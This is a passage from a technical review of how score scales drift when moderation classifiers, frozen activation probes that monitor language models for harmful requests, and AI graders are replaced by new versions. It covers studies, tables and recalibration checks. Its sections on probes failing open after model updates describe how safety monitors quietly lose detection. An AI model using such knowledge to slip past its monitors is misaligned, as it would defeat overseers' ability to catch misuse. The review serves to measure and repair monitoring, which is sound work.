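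They are also compatible with an unchanged scale, because Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences by their old scores. Imagine 10 million sentences, of which 100,000 are toxic. The old version scores 90% of the toxic sentences and 1% of the harmless ones above the cutoff, which makes 90,000 correct flags and 99,000 false alarms. The new version has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the old version's. It also flags 189,000 sentences, so the scale has not changed.

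Suppose a researcher takes 25,000 sentences that the old version flagged and 25,000 that it did not. More than half of the first group are false alarms, and the new version scores nearly all of these below the cutoff. About 14,200 sentences cross downwards and only about 270 cross upwards. This imbalance arises because selecting sentences by the old version's flags produces a sample with many old false alarms and few new ones. The same effect could partly explain the real result, in which about 10,000 sentences crossed downwards and 232 crossed upwards.

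Wu and Resnick avoid this problem because they did not select their weekly comments by score. The average score still fell in May 2022, and swapping old errors for new ones could not have caused that. The new version may have lowered scores for all comments, in which case an old cutoff lets more toxic comments through. Or it may have lowered them mainly for harmless comments that the old version had overrated, in which case the same cutoff produces fewer false alarms and misses few toxic comments. Either change would raise the calibration curve.

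Scores from both versions for the same texts would show how far the order changed. The data behind Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues' code repository, *black box api challenges* (2023), are public, so anyone can compute a rank correlation and count how many prompts would still switch between blocked and allowed if the cutoff were adjusted to block the same number as before. But the prompts have no human labels, so the result would not show which version was right about them. Wu and Resnick's 3,460 comments do have labels, so each version's AUROC on them would show whether the ranking improved, and the share of toxic comments scoring above 0.5 would show whether the old cutoff had begun to miss more of them.

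### What reliance on the service cost

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. According to the review, researchers chose cutoffs study by study and often didn't report them, and nobody can properly compare results from different years. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to reproduce the scores either.

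Some of the reported failures have nothing to do with where the cutoff is. When researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human ratings of political incivility, the best F1 at any cutoff was 0.33, so the score was a poor measure of incivility. Differences between languages look more like a fault that a single cutoff makes worse. For example, an abusive word scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi.

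Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from a language model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and the model then scores better on the final test for not producing it. A grader whose errors were independent of Perspective's might reveal the problem.

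The review records how researchers used the scores, but not how many published findings would change under another version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their tools, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

Between May and August 2026, before Perspective API's closure, researchers used it to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released the results with the date of each query in place of a version number. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts, whose texts now have scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. An operator who moves to another classifier can also use the collection as an anchor set, running the new classifier on the same texts and looking for the cutoff that comes closest to the old one.

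### OpenAI's warning and its calibrated scores

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm. OpenAI is more open than Jigsaw was about how updates can affect cutoffs. In its guide, it says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that custom policies based on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, but a developer who relies on the flag leaves the choice of cutoff to OpenAI.

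In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the model behind its Moderation API with one built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new scores better represent the probability that a text violates the relevant policy, and they will be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". Calibration should help with consistency, because a calibrated score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a violation, and a later version can reproduce that meaning.

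However, calibration holds only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose the scores are calibrated on traffic in which 10% of texts break the rules, and a developer uses them on a site where 1% do. If the scores are distributed as before among texts that break the rules and among texts that don't, a text that scores 0.5 on that site has only about an 8% chance of breaking the rules. Jigsaw also adjusted its scores to a fixed reference set, and they still shifted on web text and news comments.

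Two calibrated versions can also block very different numbers of texts at the same cutoff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful. The old version scores 400 texts at 0.25, including all the harmful ones, and the rest at 0. The new version separates harmful from harmless texts better. It scores 100 texts at 0.8, 80 of them harmful, and the other 900 at about 0.02. Both versions are calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.3 blocks no texts under the old version and 100 under the new one.

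OpenAI has apparently not yet had to keep its promise of consistency, since its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the 2024 model as the one behind the service. The document reports an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no calibration figures. AUPRC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so developers can't use these figures to tell what a score of 0.5 means now, or to check later whether a new model has changed that.

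## What happens to a frozen detector when the model beneath it is updated?

Perspective's scores changed because Jigsaw retrained the classifier itself. If a detector takes its input from another model, its scores can also change when that model is updated, even if the detector stays the same.

The main example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations. A developer builds one by running a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts through the model, recording the activations at one layer, and fitting a classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes against misuse of its chatbot. The best probes in that work detected requests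 for help with cyberattacks about as well as a separate language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The simplest probes are linear. If $x$ is the list of activations for a prompt, the score is

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,$$

where training fixes the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

When the developer replaces the model, the same prompt produces different activations. If the activations change by $d$, the score changes by $w\cdot d$, even though $w$, $b$ and the cutoff stay the same. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attribute the problem to the probe's rule, which applies to one model's activations and may not suit another's. They instead describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, and their probes lost less accuracy after updates than standard ones. But they judge accuracy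 mainly by AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank cases and doesn't depend on where the cutoff is.

The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose a probe reads two activations and its score is the first minus the second. An update that adds 5 to both leaves every score unchanged, while one that adds 0.5 to only the first raises every score by 0.5. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, makes the general point that only movement along the probe's weight vector $w$ affects the score.

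### The mechanism with bell curves

Suppose the scores of harmless cases are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and those of harmful cases with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 2.33 then blocks 1% of harmless cases and catches 75% of harmful ones.

The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is also normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

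$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.983,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Shifting or stretching all the scores leaves AUROC at 0.983, as any other strictly increasing function would.

| Effect of the update on all scores | AUROC | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Down by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
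| Up by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Multiplied by 1.3 | 0.983 | 3.7% | 89% |
| Multiplied by 1.3, then up by 0.5 | 0.983 | 8.0% | 94% |

A downward shift of 1 in the scores halves the share of harmful cases caught, and the operator gets no complaints about blocked requests to signal the problem. An upward shift catches more harmful cases, but only because it has the same effect as a stricter cutoff.

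The same shift multiplies false alarms by more when the cutoff originally blocked fewer harmless cases. If every score rises by 0.5, the share of harmless cases blocked is multiplied by 3.4 for a cutoff that originally blocked 1% of them, and by 2.5 for one that blocked 5%.

### Sixteen updates of public models

Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far real updates move the operating point in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained each probe on 3,200 labelled prompts and set its cutoff to flag 1% of a separate group of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later release without changing the probe or cutoff. To reduce the influence of chance, they used five probes for each test and split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the cutoff and another for testing it.

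Shire and Kim tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 test cells. They define a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less. The probe failed closed in ten cells and open in one, and its rate stayed between these limits in the other seven.

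The table shows eight of the cells. A base model is trained only to continue text. Its developer trains it further to make an instruct model, which follows instructions.

| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396, 0.791 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413, 0.681 | 0.920, 0.921 |
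| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of instruction training | 5.9 | 0.710, 0.898 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420, 0.570 | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371, 0.427 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, both instruct | 1.2 | 0.732, 0.741 | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first to second stage of instruction training | 0.8 | 0.825, 0.778 | 0.987, 0.986 |
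| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738, 0.365 | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst cell, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is 17.4 instead of 15 because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 splits of the prompts.) On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in this cell and changed by no more than that in any other.

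The cell that failed open is more worrying for safety. When Mistral 7B Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, almost exactly as it does in the bell-curve example when every score moves down by 1. The detection rate rose in all ten cells that failed closed.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) had proposed treating a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of the 18 cells meets either condition. Duan found, however, that fine-tuning often damages a frozen probe's ranking. In the bell-curve example, AUROC would fall by 0.05 only if the gap between the two means shrank from 3 to about 2.1.

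The overall false-positive rate can also hide a larger change among safe prompts that sound dangerous. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the overall rate was 1.2 times the old one, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest. In another test of the Mistral base-to-instruct update, at a deeper layer, the probe flagged 5% of these prompts before the update and 48% after.

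Tsatsos found a similar pattern in distilled models, which a developer makes by training a base model on another model's written reasoning. Across four base models, the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011 in either direction. But the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts they flagged at their default cutoff went from 29–42% to 38–68%. Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes but should recalibrate the cutoff for each new dataset. The false alarms suggest they should also recalibrate it for each new model.

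### Two phases that differ in several ways

In the first phase of Shire and Kim's two-phase study, eight of the nine cells failed closed. In the second, two failed closed and one failed open.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from base to instruct, one from base to newer base | Four new releases of instruct models, five steps of instruction training |
| How they chose the updates | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any test scores existed |
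| Format of the prompts | Plain text | Each instruct model's own chat format |
| Activations that the probe reads | Average over the whole prompt | Average over the user's message |
| Harmless prompts used to set the cutoff | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Source of the prompts | Aegis 2.0, with two updates repeated on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix |

Turning a base model into an instruct model may do more damage than later updates. The four later steps of instruction training in the second phase fit this idea, since they changed the false-positive rate by factors of only 0.78 to 1.06. But the phases differ in so many ways that the study can't show which difference is responsible. In both second-phase cells that failed closed, the text around the user's message also changed. For example, Llama 3.1 Instruct adds a default system message, and OLMo 2 went from plain text to a chat format.

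The direction of a failure can depend on how the probe reads the model. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position in the formatted prompt. Three cells failed open and none failed closed. For the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the multiple fell from 2.25 with the original probes to just under 0.5 with these.

The counts of failures are descriptive, because Shire and Kim chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first scores and wrote down the classification of the 18 cells only after all the scores existed. Four of the ten cells that failed closed are close calls, since their range of results over the 1,000 divisions includes a multiple below 2. One cell is too little evidence to say how often probes fail open. The study covers open models with up to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial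 ones. Shire and Kim also assume that an operator would leave the probe and cutoff alone after an update, and they offer no evidence that any company does.

### Mean and spread explain most of the change

A shift and a stretch were enough to produce every row of the bell-curve table. Shire and Kim tested whether they are also enough to explain real updates. If harmless prompts had a mean score of $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, their two-moment model replaces each old score $x$ with

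$$\tilde{x}=\mu_1+(x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

The next step is to count how many new scores reach the old cutoff. In the last row of the bell-curve table, for example, a harmless case with an old score of 2 would move to $0.5+2\times1.3=3.1$, which is above the cutoff of 2.33. This method doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

Shire and Kim registered three predictions about this model before any second-phase test scores existed. (They recorded them in their own repository, not in a public registry.) They tested the predictions on 63 combinations of update and layer, and all three held:

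- On a logarithmic scale, the actual changes in the false-positive rate rose roughly one for one with the modelled changes. The slope was 0.91, with an interval that included 1.
- The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in at least 80% of combinations. The figure was 90.5%.
- It did better than a version that allowed only a shift and no stretch, which came that close in 73.0%.

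The 90.5% figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the false-positive rate hardly changed in most of these combinations. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model's estimate was close in 77%, and the estimate from the shift alone was close in 41%. The model also uses the mean and spread of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it can't forecast a change before those prompts are available.

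The updates did not remove the information the probe needs. When Shire and Kim retrained probes on the updated models, AUROC changed by a median of only 0.002.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B to see which kinds of training move the scores. They trained one version on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety data. After 25 training steps, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved 51 units in the safety version and 29 in the general one, in both cases almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. Only the part of the movement along that direction affects the score, and it was about 2.1 units for the safety version and −0.04 for the general one. The detection rate at the old cutoff rose by 27 percentage points for the safety version and 4 for the general one.

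Shire and Kim predicted that the safety data would do more damage than the general data, and it did after 25, 100 and 400 steps. A prediction that damage would grow with more training did not hold. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but each version comes from a single training run, and they don't claim to have shown the cause.

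### A check that needs no new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts that set the cutoff can run them through the updated model. They serve as an anchor set for comparing the old and new scales. Shire and Kim's check takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update and, treating both sets of scores as bell curves, estimates how much the false-positive rate at the cutoff $c$ has changed:

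$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((c-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((c-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}.$$

The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the bell-curve example, raising every score by 0.5 gives a $G$ of 3.4. An upward shift of about 0.27 or a downward shift of about 0.25 is enough to trigger the alarm.

Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of first-phase cell and layer. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or halved. The table compares the check with three others, including a rule that raises an alarm when a probe meets either of Duan's conditions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a test for any difference between two sets of scores.

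| Check | Alarms when the rate had doubled or halved | False alarms otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the cutoff | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |

The direct count is simpler than the estimate and does about as well. Neither is perfect, partly because the sample is small. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten score above the cutoff, and chance typically moves that number by about three. These rates are descriptive, although Shire and Kim correctly predicted that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would give more false alarms than their check.

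Comparing the models' activations is not a reliable way to tell whether an update has changed a frozen probe's false-positive rate. In the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, that rate tripled even though the activations' similarity, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, stayed at or above 0.99 at every layer.

Every check can miss a change that affects only harmful prompts. Suppose the mean score of harmful cases in the bell-curve example falls from 3 to 2.2 while harmless scores stay the same. The detection rate then drops from 75% to 45%. $G$ stays at 1 because it uses only harmless cases, and AUROC falls by 0.043, just short of Duan's limit. To notice the change, an operator would have to rescore some labelled harmful prompts and count how many still reach the cutoff.

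### Resetting the cutoff on stored harmless prompts

In the repair that worked best, the operator scores the same stored prompts with the updated model and chooses a new cutoff that flags 1% of them. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target. These are averages over many resets. A single reset on 1,000 prompts would typically give a false-positive rate between 0.7% and 1.3%.

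Resetting the cutoff doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught rose from 40% to 79% at the old cutoff, but resetting the cutoff to bring false positives back to 1% lowered it to 35%. The apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind. In most other first-phase cells, the detection rate after the reset was close to its old value or above it.

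Resetting the cutoff also can't restore a ranking that has got worse. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) illustrates this with artificial scores. A large shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed cutoff from 0.735 to 0.550, and a new cutoff recovered 91% of the loss. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, a new cutoff recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

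Operators who have live traffic but no stored prompts could choose the new cutoff so that it flags the same share of traffic as before. In the first phase, this kept false positives at 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. But like any rule that blocks a fixed share of cases, this method fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. When that share rose to 5% after the update, the method set the cutoff far too high, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

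Another repair keeps the cutoff and adjusts the activations. A probe usually first subtracts each activation's average over its training prompts, so an operator can recompute these averages with the updated model. This worked reasonably well when the averages came from the original training prompts, half of which were harmful. When they came from live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, false positives rose to between 5 and 24 times the target, and the result was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells. The average activation in such traffic is close to that of a harmless prompt, so after recentring, ordinary harmless prompts get scores that used to fall midway between the two groups. In the bell-curve example, this would raise every score by about 1.5 and block about 20% of harmless cases.

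Duan recommends a third repair, which learns a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions on their first-phase cells, and both kept AUROC high. But the false-positive rate at the old cutoff was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with one version and in six with the other.

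## What changes when an AI grader is replaced by its successor?

An AI grader's marks come directly from a language model, so a new model means a new grader. To set one up, a developer writes a prompt with a rubric and a scale, has the model mark each item, and chooses a cutoff. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses a grader based on ShieldGemma 9B to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5, and counts those rated 4 or 5 as misaligned.

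When a newer model comes out, teams often switch to it but keep the old prompt and pass mark. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, give two reasons for this. Validating a prompt again for every release is expensive, which undercuts one of the main attractions of AI graders, their low cost. People also expect a more capable model to grade at least as well as the old one.

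Zhang and Yang tested another common assumption, that newer graders are stricter. They collected 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, with human reviewers' scores and confirmed weaknesses, and did not change the texts between gradings. They compared three pairs of models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these models' files, so Zhang and Yang could be sure which version they were using. In this study a higher mark means better quality, and a proposal passes at 6 or above.

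Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). Most of the other results come from a separate pool of 220. Zhang and Yang preregistered the work in six stages, fixing the prompts, settings and analysis code for each stage before any grader produced marks for it.

### A model of how graders change

Zhang and Yang describe the mark that version $v$ gives to proposal $x$ as

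$$s_v(x)=g_v\bigl(w_v\cdot z(x)+b_v\bigr).$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the proposal's merits on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ gives each criterion's weight, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a mark. The three faults from the start correspond to changes in these parts. A new offset moves the scale's origin, new weights change the order of proposals, and a flatter $g_v$ loses resolution.

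Suppose proposal A scores 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, proposal B scores 2 and 4, and the old grader adds the two scores. Both proposals get 6 and pass. If the new grader takes 1 off every total, both get 5 and fail, and lowering the pass mark to 5 lets them pass again. If the new grader multiplies soundness by 1.5 and novelty by 0.5 before adding, A gets 7 and B gets 5. No formula based only on the old totals could predict this difference, because both old totals were 6.

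Zhang and Yang prove when an exact conversion exists. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number $c$, the function

$$h(s)=g_n\Bigl(c\,\bigl(g_o^{-1}(s)-b_o\bigr)+b_n\Bigr)$$

turns every old mark into the new one, where $o$ and $n$ stand for the old and new versions. The new equivalent of a pass mark of 6 is then $h(6)$. If the weights change in any other way and the proposals are varied enough, no increasing function will work.

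This happens because some trade-offs between criteria leave the old mark unchanged but raise the new one. In the example, adding a point of soundness and removing a point of novelty does this. If one proposal ranks slightly below another under the old version but has much more soundness and much less novelty, the new version can rank it higher.

Nobody can observe $z$ or $w$, so the study infers the kind of change from its symptoms. The model also assumes that both versions see the same merits in a proposal, which is doubtful. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' written reasons wherever the mark had moved by at least a point. The reasons were essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. (No human checked these comparisons.)

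### Three successors, three different changes

The table gives each shift in standard deviations of the marks. The last two columns show Kendall's coefficient between the two versions and between two rounds of marking by the same version.

| Change of grader | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Old against new | Same version twice (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
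| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Qwen's shift shows that newer graders are not always stricter. Qwen 3.6 was also better than its predecessor at telling sound anchors from flawed ones. The two versions' rankings agreed only slightly less than repeated rankings by the same version, so most of the apparent reordering is noise from grading each proposal once.

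Gemma's average shift was small and compatible with zero because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the top third.

Zhang and Yang read this reversal as a sign that the order changed. The reversal alone is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a grader that spread the scores out but kept the order would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The drop in Kendall's coefficient to 0.51, well below either version's agreement with itself, is better evidence.

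The successor's ranking may well be better. Gemma 4's marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. An operator could therefore switch to a much better grader and find that the old pass mark no longer represents the same standard.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same mark, so at least 93% pass if that mark meets the cutoff, and at most 7% pass if it doesn't. The grader has almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, though the average mark makes the change look like greater leniency.

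The model had evidently read the proposals, since it wrote specific reasons for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a mark, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones, unlike its predecessor. Changing the randomness of its output did not affect the marks, but rewording the prompt restored some of their spread. On 48 pieces of code, the same model used the scale fairly normally, though it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old version.

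A newer model might mark differently because it has more subject knowledge. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. But the lists covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed, so the test doesn't show what effect expert notes would have.

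### Correcting the average and correcting single marks

Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors to convert old marks to new ones. They had decided in advance that the line should remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, but it met this target for neither Qwen nor Gemma. For Qwen, it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, the line was far too steep because the old version had given every anchor a mark between 6 and 8, which left too narrow a range to fit.

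A more representative sample helped with Qwen. With 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the line typically removed 81% of the average gap and met the two-thirds requirement in 77% of trials. With Gemma, it met the requirement in only 23% of trials.

Even for Qwen, the correction barely brought the old and new marks closer on individual proposals. A line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the differences between them only from 1.14 to 1.06. Suppose, for example, that the old version gives four proposals a 5 and the new one gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. Adding 0.5 to the old marks makes the averages equal, but the four marks are still off by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. No correction based only on the old mark can remove all of these errors, because it must give all four proposals the same corrected mark.

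Much of the remaining disagreement between the Qwen versions is probably noise. When both versions marked the pool a second time, their differences on single proposals had a split-half reliability of 0.25, where 1 means the differences repeat exactly, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Averaging several marks per proposal should therefore help with Qwen, but with Gemma an operator would have to mark the proposals again with the new version.

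### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

The clearest case of a misplaced cutoff comes from Zhang and Yang, who applied the same prompt to two dated versions of OpenAI's commercial models. The average mark on the 48 anchors fell from 5.96 with GPT-5.4 to 5.25 with GPT-5.5, or 0.45 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 separated sound from flawed anchors almost as well as GPT-5.4, but with the pass mark at 6, 12.5% of the anchors passed under one version and failed under the other.

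The shift was larger on the pool of 220 proposals, where GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations and the two versions gave different pass/fail decisions on 33% of proposals. If marks followed a bell curve, a uniform shift of this size could change at most about 29% of decisions, and it would change that many only if the pass mark lay midway between the two versions' averages. The shift could explain most of the disagreement, but probably not all.

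Zhang and Yang then used isotonic regression on the anchors to fit an increasing function from old marks to new ones. Converting GPT-5.4's marks with this function reduced disagreements between its decisions and GPT-5.5's from 72 to 42, or 19% of proposals. Some of the remaining disagreements come from changes in how the proposals were ranked. The membership of the top 30% changed by 27% between versions, compared with 18% when GPT-5.5 marked the pool twice.

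This conversion brings old marks into line with the new standard. An operator who wants to keep the old standard would instead need to lower the pass mark for GPT-5.5, to about 5.3 going by the averages on the anchors. The disagreement figures don't show which standard is better, because they compare the two versions with each other and not with human reviewers.

Zhang and Yang preregistered a test of whether conversion would improve the choice of the top 30%. Conversion made no difference, because it keeps the order. They calculated the effect at the pass mark, the drop from 33% to 19%, afterwards.

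A second commercial pair differed in the opposite direction. On the same anchors and prompt, DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper v4-flash, and 17% of decisions changed.

### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang used these results to design a check to run before a new grader takes over. The old and new graders each grade a few dozen anchors several times, about 200 calls in all, and the operator then asks three questions in order.

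| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new version stopped telling items apart? | Over half the items get the same mark, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Mark everything again, or keep the old version |
| Has only the scale moved? | Over 10% of decisions change at the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

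Zhang and Yang chose the trigger values by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after seeing results from the open models. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs are a fairer test because they came later. Under the rule, both pairs needed recalibration, and recalibrating for GPT did reduce disagreement on the pool.

However, the rule fixed in advance for this test used only the 0.30 and 10% triggers. Under the second question in the table, the GPT pair would have counted as a change of order, because the two versions' Kendall coefficient on the anchors was 0.85, lower than each version's coefficient with itself (0.89 and 0.92). A very small change in order can set off that trigger, and marking everything again is a lot of work if recalibration would correct most of the decisions.

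Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. They overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's, which showed 12.5% disagreement on the anchors but 33% on the pool. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a working grader if the set included both sound and flawed items, but they advise checking a larger sample when a result is close to a trigger.

The anchors must also be the same kind of text the grader will mark. Qwen clearly shifted towards leniency on proposals, but hardly at all on computer code. The main evidence comes from one kind of text, and five pairs of models are too few to estimate how often each fault occurs.

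Keeping the old grader is not always possible or safe. In another study, a provider withdrew access to one of the graders partway through. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) finds that most of the unchanged graders it examines have trouble judging replies from newer chatbots.

### Essay marks that moved while the correlation stayed

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the study that lost a grader. It was a preregistered test of 12 AI graders on 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The table shows what happened at five version changes. Weighted kappa measures agreement with human marks and, unlike correlation, falls when marks are on the wrong scale.

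| Change of grader | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, then 0.51 | 0.32, then 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, then 0.53 | 0.36, then 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, then 0.56 | 0.36, then 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, then 0.50 | 0.18, then 0.33 |
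| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, then 0.53 | 0.38, then 0.38 |

The correlation never fell, even when the average mark dropped by 133 points. A school that checked only the correlation would have approved Sonnet 4.6 and then seen its students appear to get much worse. Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa would stay flat too, but it moved clearly in four of the five cases. But weighted kappa doesn't show whether the marks went up or down.

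Marking the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version with 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline on average.

Calibration did less for single pass-or-fail decisions. With Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human mark. Adding a constant to the marks cut this to 10%, but the share that passed despite a failing human mark rose from 1% to 16%. The human marks came from online correction services and are themselves imperfect.

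Yu and colleagues found similar changes in graders that rate from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. When they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B and kept the prompt, the correlation with human grades rose from 0.54 to 0.55, but the share of grades that matched exactly fell from 58% to 43%. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact matches from 56% to 36%, but lowered the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.56.

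The effect depended on the prompt. With a second method, which has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, the same GPT replacement raised exact matches from 39% to 45%. A successor that was better on average could also make new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right.

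### Did the grader change, or the product?

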